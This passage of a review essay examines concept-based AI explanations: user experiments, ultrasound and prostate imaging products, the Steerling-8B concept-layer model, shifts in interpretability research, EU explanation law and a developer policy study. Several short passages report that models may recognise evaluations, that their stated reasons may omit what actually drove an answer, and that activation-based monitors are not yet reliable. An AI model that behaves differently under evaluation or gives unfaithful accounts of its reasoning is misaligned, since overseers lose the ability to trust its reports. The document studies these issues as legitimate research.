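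Concepts did help with the emails that the model had misclassified. People who saw fixed concepts judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. An explanation should help people catch a model's errors in this way, but the difference was barely significant, and Bogani and colleagues report no such advantage for people who could change the concepts.

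With the sparrows, the significant gains over unaided people came only on birds the model identified correctly. Unaided people got 74% of those birds right, people shown only the model's answer got 85%, and the groups shown concepts got 89% to 90%. On the birds the model got wrong, people who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time. The published averages imply that unaided people got around 70% of these right, so the model's output may have led some users away from a correct answer, though the difference was not significant.

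The overall results may have been weaker for emails partly because people already felt able to judge them. They gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their answers, compared with 12% for the sparrows. The email concepts were also harder to verify. When two of the researchers independently labelled the items by hand, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

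The model was poor at detecting some email concepts too. On a larger set of test emails, it found only 7% of those labelled as asking the reader to open an attachment. Someone looking at such an email would therefore usually see a grey box for "attachment interaction". The model still classified about 92% of the test emails correctly, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the displayed concepts will make sense.

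Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, can easily check the concepts, and are willing to interact with them. This is plausible, but the sparrows were both less familiar than the emails and easier to describe, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the first two conditions.

The email task was also artificial in that the researchers removed the senders' addresses. They did this because a suspicious address is a strong clue and none of the concepts covered it. Office workers who can see the address may gain less from a list of concepts.

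The sparrow study excluded 209 of the 551 people recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and 130 of the 196 who failed those checks were in the unaided group. If the people who remained in that group were unusually careful, the comparison would understate how much the AI helped the others.

### People who left the concepts alone

Among people who could change the concepts, 31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study never did. The others mostly used the controls as intended. Across the whole sparrow group, people changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. People therefore left at least two thirds of the model's mistakes uncorrected, even though they had only six concepts to check.

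Changing a concept made little difference with emails. People were right 82% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 83% when they had changed none. With sparrows, they were right 88% of the time when they had made a change and 79% when they hadn't.

When Bogani and colleagues left out the 30 people who never interacted with the sparrow concepts, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. Its accuracy on birds the model had misclassified rose from 60% to 65%.

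This is the strongest evidence in the experiment for letting users change concepts, but the groups being compared are no longer random. People who clicked may have been more motivated, and the researchers had no way to remove the less motivated people from the answer-only group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because leaving out the same kind of people in the email study didn't produce a comparable improvement.

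The supplementary figures weaken this reply. In the email study, the odds of a correct answer were 1.65 times as high for people who could change the concepts as for unaided people. For those who used the controls, the odds were 2.04 times as high as for unaided people. This subgroup still did not differ significantly from the answer-only group, but leaving out inactive people moved the result in the same direction as it had with sparrows. Motivation might also matter more for studying an unfamiliar bird than for reading an ordinary email. A better test would require a randomly chosen group to confirm or change every concept before answering.

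### Trust, confidence and wrong concepts

People's overall trust in the model, measured with an eight-item questionnaire, was similar whether they had seen only its answer or its concepts as well. Those who had changed concepts were less inclined than the answer-only group to agree that the system could do better than a novice, which may have been a sensible response to seeing its mistakes.

A wrong concept can also make people reject a correct answer. Bogani and colleagues looked for this effect in the sparrow study, using only birds that the model had classified correctly. Among people who couldn't change the concepts, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct classification by 0.72. Among people who could change them, wrong concepts made almost no difference. The difference between the groups was barely significant, and the trend within each group was not significant.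 No bird had more than two wrong concepts, so the study could not show what happens when most of the concepts are wrong.

If the effect is real, it would be a particular problem for extracted concepts with unreliable names. The classifier that found a "toaster" in a photo of a junkyard might classify the photo correctly, but a user who saw the "toaster" concept might reject its answer.

Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six clinicians in which attribute scores and typical examples raised confidence in both the model's correct and incorrect predictions. They also cite an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' over-reliance on wrong suggestions from the AI. The researchers had designed those explanations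 by hand, so a poor extraction method can't account for the result.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested bottlenecks with 12 dermatology clinicians and 104 lay people. Each clinician decided whether each of ten photos showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model displayed 22 clinical signs, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider. Some clinicians also saw heat maps.

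The clinicians diagnosed 78.3% of the photos correctly, compared with 70% for the model. However, none of them worked without the AI or with only its diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped. The seven clinicians who moved a slider were right 78.6% of the time, and the five who didn't were right 78.0% of the time. Those seven made 93 changes in all, and only 14 altered the model's diagnosis.

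Furby and colleagues argue that using the sliders helped clinicians trust the model to the right degree. When clinicians moved no sliders, they agreed with the model's diagnosis on 82% of photos, more than the 70% it had got right. When they moved at least one, they agreed with its original diagnosis on 66%. But clinicians who already disagree with a diagnosis have more reason to examine the signs behind it, so the disagreement may have led them to use the sliders.

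The lay participants played 15 games of blackjack, the first without AI. The model predicted concepts, such as the total value of the player's hand, from a picture of the cards and suggested a move. Half the players had a model that was about 99% accurate, and the rest had one about 81% accurate. Furby and colleagues counted a move as correct if a standard strategy guide recommended it.

| What players saw | Correct moves with the more accurate model | Correct moves with the less accurate model |
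|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Taken together, players given concepts did significantly better than those given only a suggestion. However, the test was one-tailed, which makes significance easier to reach because it checks for a difference in only one direction, and each group had just 13 people.

Sliders brought no significant further improvement, and only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them. In the groups without heat maps, players with the less accurate model made 84.3% of moves correctly if they had used the sliders and 75.7% if they hadn't. With the more accurate model, those who used the sliders did slightly worse, at 83.8% compared with 86.6%. Correcting concepts is more useful when a model makes more mistakes, but these groups were small and players chose whether to use the sliders.

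When players used the sliders, they agreed with the model more often, but their moves didn't improve to match. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that sliders can lead people to trust a model too much. They also found that clinicians' corrections often made the concept values more accurate without making the model's diagnosis more accurate. The model evidently weighed the signs differently from the clinicians, so correcting one didn't necessarily improve the diagnosis.

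Bogani and colleagues criticise several parts of the blackjack study's design. The groups were small, and there was no group without AI support. Blackjack is also unlike the classification tasks for which people normally build bottlenecks. Players had to use a continuous slider for yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth ten, and might not have known what a value of 0.6 meant.

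The last objection applies only partly to the players, because each player's first game was unaided. Players made 74.4% of moves correctly in those games, less than in any group's later games. But they also had the least practice then, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the AI. The objection applies fully to the clinicians. Bogani and colleagues point out that the study also had no clinicians who saw only the answer or who saw concepts they couldn't change.

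In both experiments, displaying concepts without controls worked about as well as displaying them with controls. A designer might therefore start without controls, since a simple display costs less to build and takes less effort to use.

Concepts may also be useful for teaching. Bogani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people played two games unaided, then with concept-based explanations, then unaided again. The explanations improved their later unaided play, though each group had only 15 people. This result doesn't show that concepts improve decisions while people are using the AI.

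### Concepts in medical imaging

Doctors already have names for the signs they look for, so medicine should be a favourable setting for concepts. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a bottleneck to judge whether an ultrasound image was good enough for measuring a fetus. The system outlines parts of the body and scores concepts from international guidelines, such as symmetry and magnification. An operator who learns that the magnification is too low can adjust it and take another image.

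In the original study, clinicians found the outlines useful in 72.4% of cases and the concept explanations useful in 75.0%. Ud Din and colleagues, who count 46 clinicians in the study, report both figures, in different passages, as the usefulness of the explanations. In a separate check, experts agreed with 83.3% of the outlines and 74.2% of the explanations, so about a quarter of the explanations conflicted with expert judgement.

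The clinicians who rated usefulness came from six hospitals. Each reviewed 12 images that Bashir and colleagues had recorded beforehand, shown with their outlines and concepts. None received the explanations while scanning patients. The ratings therefore show that clinicians thought the feedback would be useful, but not that it would help an operator take a better image.

In another part of the study, 36 specialists compared images operators had chosen with images the model had chosen from the same recordings. They judged the two equally good 53% of the time and otherwise preferred each almost equally often. This is evidence that the model can recognise a good image, but the comparison didn't test whether the concepts are useful as advice.

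In a study of prostate scans, clinicians did use the AI to interpret images. In *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI*, Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023) trained a model on scans from 1,224 men. Its classifications came with explanations based on features from PI-RADS, the standard scoring system for prostate scans. For lesions in the ambiguous middle category, less experienced clinicians rated their confidence at an average of 4.1 out of 5 with the system and 3.4 without it. They also finished 58 seconds sooner with the system.

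Being faster and more confident helps readers only if their diagnoses are at least as accurate. The study's abstract reports no gain in the readers' accuracy, although Ud Din and colleagues say that the system improved accuracy in PI-RADS scoring. Readers saw the model's classification as well as its reasons, so the reasons may not account for all of the gain in speed and confidence. The researchers, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, suggest that the displayed features may help readers spot the model's obvious mistakes. That benefit is the most worth testing, since experts confirmed only 80% of the explanations.

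In their review, Ud Din and colleagues contrast this study with two others on prostate scans, each with ten radiologists, and take the contrast as evidence that the type of explanation matters. In one of the two, radiologists rated heat maps and similar explanations poorly, mainly because these marked the wrong places. In the other, such explanations didn't improve lesion detection.

The comparison is weak evidence because Hamm's study had only seven readers and a different design. The review also lists Grad-CAM heat maps among that study's methods, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate concepts from heat maps. Accurate explanations in the radiologists' own vocabulary may simply be better than inaccurate ones in any form.

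### The search for a test of extracted concepts

Nearly all the concepts in these experiments were predefined. Bogani and colleagues chose six per task from existing labels, reworded some for clarity and used only bird photos in which the relevant parts were visible. The concepts in the ultrasound and prostate systems came from guidelines that clinicians already knew. Extracted concepts with vague or inaccurate names would probably do worse than these carefully chosen ones, because a user has to know what a concept such as "striped chest" stands for to correct it by looking at the bird.

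In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), five gastroenterologists reviewed both kinds of concept. The model classified images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. The researchers explained it with Grad-CAM heat maps, TCAV scores for "polyp" and "instrument", and two methods that use concepts the model has learned. One makes a separate heat map for each concept, and the other groups images that the model classifies for similar reasons.

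The doctors largely agreed on what the groups represented, and many groups corresponded to recognisable findings or parts of the body. But they differed over which explanation they would want in the clinic. One chose Grad-CAM, one chose a table of typical images and their concepts, and one would switch between Grad-CAM and the concept heat maps depending on the purpose. The fourth wanted several methods together, and the fifth wanted no explanations during procedures. Ud Din and colleagues say the study showed that gastroenterologists preferred concepts to heat maps, but these answers don't support such a clear preference.

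The extracted concepts showed that, for normal images, the model relied partly on two features nobody had listed in advance: the insertion tube and a green inset showing the position of the scope. A developer should investigate this, because neither is a sign of a healthy bowel. But during an examination, most of the doctors wanted as little extra information as possible. Storås and colleagues conclude that the methods are not ready for clinical use but can help researchers and developers. They collected opinions and did not test whether any explanation changed a diagnosis.

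One study that did measure decisions used prototypes, which some researchers count as concepts. In Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images with the help of a model that had learned unnamed prototypes from its training data.

Nicolson and colleagues had ten clinicians each judge 65 images in each of three stages. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw its explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not significant, and practice could have contributed to it because that stage came last. With so few clinicians, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

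Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of heat maps with the same pattern. Thirty-five neurosurgeons assessed brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Any explanation can help less when the prediction is accurate, so a fair test of concepts has to include enough cases where the prediction is wrong.

Two other studies come close to testing extracted concepts. Furby and colleagues describe a document recommendation system that combined concepts supplied by users with automatically generated ones. When users edited the concept values, its recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. This shows that people can use such concepts to steer a system, but the improvement was in the system's choices rather than in people's own decisions. The four chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts did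 make better choices, but that study had no comparison group.

No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions lay users make when they see only an AI's answer with those they make when they also see named, automatically extracted concepts. A study could adapt Bogani's sparrow task by replacing the six predefined concepts with six that an algorithm had found and a language model had named. A further group could see the original six, to show how much the change of concepts worsened decisions. Bogani and colleagues paid participants £1.30 each, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

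## Systems that reached users and the alternatives organisations choose

Several companies sell software that displays concepts. The clearest examples are in medical imaging, where the users are doctors and the concepts come from their own guidelines. Concepts extracted from a model have mostly reached people who build or study models. Other users are more likely to get a feature attribution, a plain-language account from a language model, or no explanation of the model.

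| System | Who sees the concepts | Source of the concepts | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koios DS, for breast and thyroid ultrasound | Doctors and sonographers | Predefined, from professional guidelines | On sale in the US, with a change made after customer feedback |
| SMART-B, for breast ultrasound | Doctors | Predefined, from professional guidelines | Cleared for sale in the US, with a rollout planned for 2026 |
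| BU-CAD and SMART-T, for breast and thyroid ultrasound | Doctors and other clinicians | Predefined, from professional guidelines | On sale in the US |
| Steerling-8B, a language model, and Clarity, a platform built on it | Developers and users of the platform | About a quarter predefined, the rest extracted | Public release, with no figures on users |

The evidence in the last column is limited. US regulatory clearance allows a company to sell a medical product, but it doesn't show that hospitals have bought the product or that doctors look at the concepts.

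### Ultrasound software that reports standard descriptors

Radiologists describe a lump in an ultrasound image using terms standardised by the American College of Radiology, in a system called BI-RADS for the breast and TI-RADS for the thyroid. In TI-RADS, a nodule gets points for its composition, brightness, shape, margin and any bright spots inside it, and the total determines its risk category. These terms are predefined concepts, though software companies call them descriptors.

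The US regulator cleared the latest version of Koios DS in July (FDA, 2026). A doctor marks a thyroid nodule in two views, and the software suggests a value for each descriptor and works out the risk category. The doctor can change any of the values. If she changes the composition to "cystic or almost completely cystic", for example, the software sets the other descriptors to zero and puts the nodule in the lowest category, as TI-RADS requires. Changing a value is much like intervening in a concept bottleneck model. But the rule that turns these concepts into a category is published and the doctor already knows it, so she can predict what her correction will do.

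She can even check one concept with a measuring tool, because TI-RADS calls a nodule "taller than wide" if the ratio of two measurements exceeds a threshold. After feedback from customers, Koios added an option to calculate the shape from the measurements instead of relying on the model's prediction, which suggests that at least some customers pay attention to the descriptors. A user would have no comparable way to check an extracted concept such as "hooked shapes, often beaks".

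However, the descriptors leave out a lot of useful information, so Koios offers a second assessment, the AI Adapter, which estimates the risk of cancer directly from the images. It raises or lowers the TI-RADS point total, and the doctor can ignore it. Koios tested both on 650 nodules with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. AUC, in the table below, is the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen benign nodule, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

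| Basis of the assessment | AUC | Cancers recommended for biopsy | Benign nodules spared a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptors alone | 0.79 | 68.5% | 43.3% |
| Descriptors and adapter | 0.84 | 70.0% | 62.9% |
| Adapter alone | 0.87 | – | – |

Among 100 patients with benign nodules, the adapter would spare about 20 an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital therefore has a good reason to use it, but part of the final category then comes from a number that the doctor can't break down into concepts. This commercial product has the completeness problem because the concepts that radiologists agreed on don't capture everything in the image that helps to predict cancer. The gap was smaller on nodules from separate hospitals, where the AUC was 0.85 for the descriptors and 0.88 for the adapter.

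People who use the same word may still disagree about when it applies. The software's agreement with doctors was 0.52 for composition, 0.31 for margin and 0.14 for one kind of bright spot. The measure appears to be Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the disagreement probably arises because doctors differ among themselves, which the product is partly meant to reduce.

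FDA (2026) cleared SMART-B later the same month. The system finds a suspicious lesion in two views of the breast, suggests a BI-RADS category and describes the lesion's shape, orientation, margin, internal echo pattern and effect on the image behind it. It then drafts a report, and the doctor can change any part of the draft before approving it.

These descriptors may not explain the category beside them. SMART-T, the same company's thyroid product, calculates the category from the descriptors using the TI-RADS chart. The clearance summary mentions no such chart for SMART-B and lists the category and the descriptors as separate outputs. SMART-B may therefore produce the two independently, and a doctor who sees "irregular" next to a high category may wrongly assume that the shape led to the category.

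Both breast products helped doctors in tests. Innolitics' *See-Mode Augmented Reporting Tool, Breast (SMART-B)* (2026), a copy of the regulator's record, reports that 16 radiologists read 589 cases with and without SMART-B, at least a month apart, and that their average AUC was 0.073 higher with it. This version of AUC also required them to locate the lesion correctly. In a similar study of an earlier version of Koios DS, 15 doctors read 900 breast cases and their AUC rose by 0.037. They also agreed with one another more, as the average correlation between two readers' assessments rose from 0.54 to 0.68.

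Neither study had a group that saw the software's assessment without the descriptors, so the whole improvement might have come from the software locating the lesion and suggesting a category.

SMART-B, whose commercial name is DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound (Imaging Technology News, 2026), may soon reach many radiologists. DeepHealth's parent company, RadNet, plans to offer it across its network of imaging centres by the end of 2026, according to Healthcare Dive. But neither SMART-B nor Koios DS brings concepts to lay users. Koios DS is "not for use by patients", according to its clearance summary, and SMART-B's output is for qualified doctors.

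### A language model with a concept layer

The most ambitious attempt to sell concept-based models outside medicine comes from Guide Labs, which builds concepts into a language model. *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the company's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Before producing the next words, the model represents the text in three parts: about 33,000 "known" concepts learned from labels, about 100,000 concepts discovered during training, and a remainder for whatever the concepts don't capture.

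A user can click on a passage of the model's output and see a ranked list of concepts. Some describe tone, such as "clinical", and others describe subject matter, such as methods of genetic alteration. The user can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. The final step adds up the contributions of the concepts and the remainder, so the numbers beside the concepts do determine the output. Concepts supply more than 84% of the total contribution, and removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks.

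A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, questions this. It likens the concept layer to a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output, and suggests that training the layer to match labels could make the model appear interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect. The arithmetic partly answers this objection, because changing a concept's value does change the output. But it doesn't show that the value labelled "clinical" is free of the leakage found in concept bottleneck models, or how the earlier layers computed the concept values.

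The 84% figure includes both known and discovered concepts. Guide Labs reports that the model detects known concepts well, with an AUC of 0.962, but a discovered concept still needs a name before a non-expert can use it.

Guide Labs has since launched Clarity, a platform based on a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions. The company invites organisations to become partners and presents the platform as a way to trace and control the model's output. Clarity is offered to developers and businesses, and there is no evidence yet that ordinary readers consult the concepts. The company's later report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), argues that capability and interpretability can improve together as models grow. If that holds for the largest models too, developers will have less reason to avoid built-in concepts for fear of losing accuracy, but a list of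 133,000 concepts would be no easier for lay users to read.

Other extracted concepts, such as those on the Neuronpedia website, are publicly available, but they belong to particular layers of particular language models and are useful mainly to people who study those models.

### Does an agreed vocabulary make the difference?

These cases suggest that concepts reach non-experts mainly where a profession already has an agreed vocabulary. All the ultrasound products use terms that radiologists had already standardised, and so did the obstetric system that clinicians at six hospitals reviewed. This means the companies don't have to find or name the concepts, past reports can supply training labels, and users already know the terms.

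But an agreed vocabulary can't be the only thing that made concepts worth displaying in ultrasound software. Birdwatchers have one too, and experienced birdwatchers in the Merlin interviews asked for terms such as "wingbars", yet the app identified birds without giving reasons.

One likely reason is that the descriptors are part of the doctor's work. A radiologist has to describe a lesion in her report whether or not she uses AI, and SMART-B saves her time by filling in the descriptions. She might welcome this even if she never treated the descriptions as reasons for the software's assessment. In that case, their success is weak evidence of demand for explanations. A Merlin user doesn't have to describe the bird to anybody, so a list of traits is just extra reading.

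The sample is also biased, because US medical companies have to publish a summary of what their software displays, but banks and insurers don't. The confirmed products all come from ultrasound, which was a promising place to look because it has standard terms. The pattern is plausible, but a few products from one branch of medicine can't establish it. A widely used consumer app that displayed extracted concepts would be a clear counterexample.

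### Attribution and explanations in plain words

Most organisations that explain a model use feature attribution, which works on models they already have and is available in free software. A bank that scores loan applications has little reason to search its model for concepts, because its tables already have named columns such as "income" and "missed payments". The choice of software can be confusing, though. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the 24 people who had worked with attribution named 16 techniques between them.

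Heat maps remain in use despite evidence that people misread them, and later accounts have exaggerated some of that evidence. The online workers in the 2017 experiment with captioned pictures saw only heat maps, but Yeh and colleagues write that people were nearly always right when they saw TCAV scores instead. The original paper showed TCAV's success by comparing its scores with what the classifiers were known to rely on. That comparison doesn't prove that users would understand concepts if an organisation switched to them.

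Language models offer a different kind of explanation, which users can get by asking. Suppose a company uses a language model to filter emails, and an employee asks why it flagged a message. The answer might be that the message "creates a false sense of urgency". This looks just like a concept-based explanation, but nobody had to extract a concept, name it or design a display. The employee can also ask a follow-up question or request simpler wording. The company doesn't need access to the model's activations, which many commercial services don't provide.

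The model generates its answer as a plausible reply to the question, and nothing guarantees that the answer describes the calculation behind the decision. The model may have flagged the message because of the sender's address but mention urgency because people who write about phishing often do. The employee can check whether the message is urgent, but not whether urgency affected the model's decision.

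This gap may be widening. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, worries that more of a model's thinking now happens outside its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Such a model could give a correct answer and a sensible account of it that leaves out most of what determined the answer. A fluent account is therefore weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, though any particular account may still be accurate.

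A company could also combine the two approaches by giving a language model the results of an attribution or concept-based method and asking it to explain them simply. This would probably improve the wording, but the explanation would be no more faithful than those results, and the language model might add reasons that the method did not find.

### What the builders of models decided

Companies that develop language models have more expertise and computing power than almost any other potential user of extracted concepts. Yet some have become less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders, partly because simpler methods did better on practical tasks.

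AxBench, a benchmark released in January 2025, compared sparse autoencoders with several other methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. One task was to detect whether a text contained a given concept, and the other was to steer the model's writing towards it. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. For detection, one of the best methods was to average the model's activations for texts with the concept and subtract the average for texts without it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either task.

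Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion two months later. It had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, and the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

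In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a broader change at DeepMind. The team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, gives the example of Anthropic's investigation into whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being evaluated. The people who need answers to such questions are the staff responsible for the model's safety, who can interpret results that would mean little to a customer.

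These findings count more against extracted concepts than against concepts in general, because the linear probe and the averaging method both find a direction for a concept that somebody has chosen in advance, much as TCAV does. The results favour predefined concepts when people know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. They don't test the main advantage of extraction, which is that it can reveal something nobody thought to look for, such as the basketball players' jerseys. The steering test also depends on finding the right entry in the autoencoder's list, and a name that describes when an entry is active may not describe its effect on the model's writing.

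The companies also continued to work on the method. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its largest collection of sparse autoencoders, after deciding to give the research lower priority. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and presents a new variant. A team can use a method regularly without believing that it will lead to a complete explanation of a model.

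Anthropic announced its own change of direction in December 2026. According to Lindsey, the interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. The team has made progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity directly into text, and Anthropic builds monitors for deployed models on such tools. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

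This kind of translation needs no fixed list of concepts, so nobody has to name thousands of entries or decide how many to show. Because the text comes from the model's activations, it might also reveal something missing from the explanation the model gives when asked for its reasons. But the translation can be wrong too, and a lay reader would have no way to tell. For now, Anthropic's staff use it to catch and investigate unwanted behaviour. The public learns of the results, if at all, from reports such as those the company publishes about security incidents.

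Some researchers think the extraction step may be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that people can understand most of a network's individual units directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to separate them. In an older image classifier, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. If it is right, developers could skip the difficult extraction step, but they would still have to name the units and choose a few to show users.

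### What the law asks for

Legal requirements could create demand for better explanations even if users don't ask for them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It said the company that ran the check had to explain intelligibly how it had used her data, and that just handing over a formula wouldn't be enough.

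The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on certain high-risk systems seriously affects someone. The right covers areas such as credit scoring and recruitment. The person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Neither law prescribes a technical method. A bank could probably meet much of the requirement with a letter that names the main facts behind a refusal and describes how the score affected the decision. It could take those facts from a feature attribution, or from a scoring model simple enough to need no separate explanation method. The laws therefore give organisations a reason to explain decisions, but little reason to use concepts to do so.

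So far, regulation doesn't seem to motivate most people who work with explanations. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, only three respondents (8.8%) said that compliance was a goal of their recent project, compared with 58.8% each for understanding patterns in data and increasing trust. Most respondents were academics, though, and a survey of bank compliance departments would probably give a different result.

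### What developers write when policy demands an explanation

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* tested whether a written requirement leads developers to produce explanations that end users can understand. The 194 participants were graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning, and 29% had worked in industry as data scientists or software engineers. Each spent about eight hours on explanations for an imaginary device that nurses or volunteers would use to screen people for diabetic eye disease. They had to explain both the device in general, as a handbook might, and an individual result.

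In the first experiment, 124 participants each worked under one of six versions of a policy. Some got a single sentence asking for plain-language documentation and clear explanations, while others also got a detailed list of requirements. Some versions gave the policy's purpose as helping people work with AI, some gave it as protecting their dignity, and others gave no purpose. These differences had little effect. Participants tended to write about what they already understood, such as the model's accuracy, and often ignored the rest.

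To explain individual results, 98% included an image with highlighted pixels or regions. They used tools from existing libraries, mainly Anchors (63%) and LIME (19%). In almost half of these explanations, they didn't say what the highlighted areas meant. The course had taught both tools, so developers without that training might have chosen differently. Still, the results show how easily people can install an attribution tool and treat its output as a finished explanation.

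The researchers judged that 88% of the solutions would probably make no sense to a user without expertise in machine learning. Many contained terms such as "confusion matrix" or "kappa", and one printed a row of raw attribution scores for the pixels along the top of the image. Readers would also have needed medical knowledge to understand 22% of the explanations for patients, which used terms such as "neovascularization". Two thirds of participants didn't relate the explanation to the patient's care, such as what to do next.

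In the second experiment, the other 70 participants were told who the readers would be and graded on whether they followed the policy. Compliance improved on most points, but only 20% stated which personal data the device had used, and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm. Participants discussed the device's limits and its place in medical care better, but their explanations weren't noticeably easier to understand. The policy required an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old. Only four explanations of individual results in the two experiments met it, and no participant met it for both tasks.

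The researchers judged the explanations themselves. They had interviewed doctors and patients but didn't ask any of them to read the explanations, and they acknowledge that they may have been harsher than ordinary users. The participants were students and had no access to the medical experts a company developing such a device would normally consult. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy document can't replace training and advice, but the 88% isn't an estimate of how many commercial explanations fail.

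A concept-based tool probably would not have solved the problem by itself either. A list of correctly detected signs might have replaced the unexplained highlighting, but an entry such as "neovascularization: 0.87" would have been no clearer to a patient. One of the few successful participants wrote that the scan showed a serious condition involving abnormal new blood vessels, that it could lead to blindness, and that the patient should urgently see an eye specialist. This explanation uses a medical concept, but it is useful because it also tells the patient how serious the condition is and what to do about it.

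Even that explanation contained more than some professionals wanted. The clinicians the researchers spoke to preferred to give patients the result, the next step and a number to call with questions. In other research, end users mostly said they didn't want technical details, which they didn't expect to understand. They cared more about whether an organisation was using AI, what data it used and whether an outside body had checked it. An organisation can answer these questions without looking inside the model.
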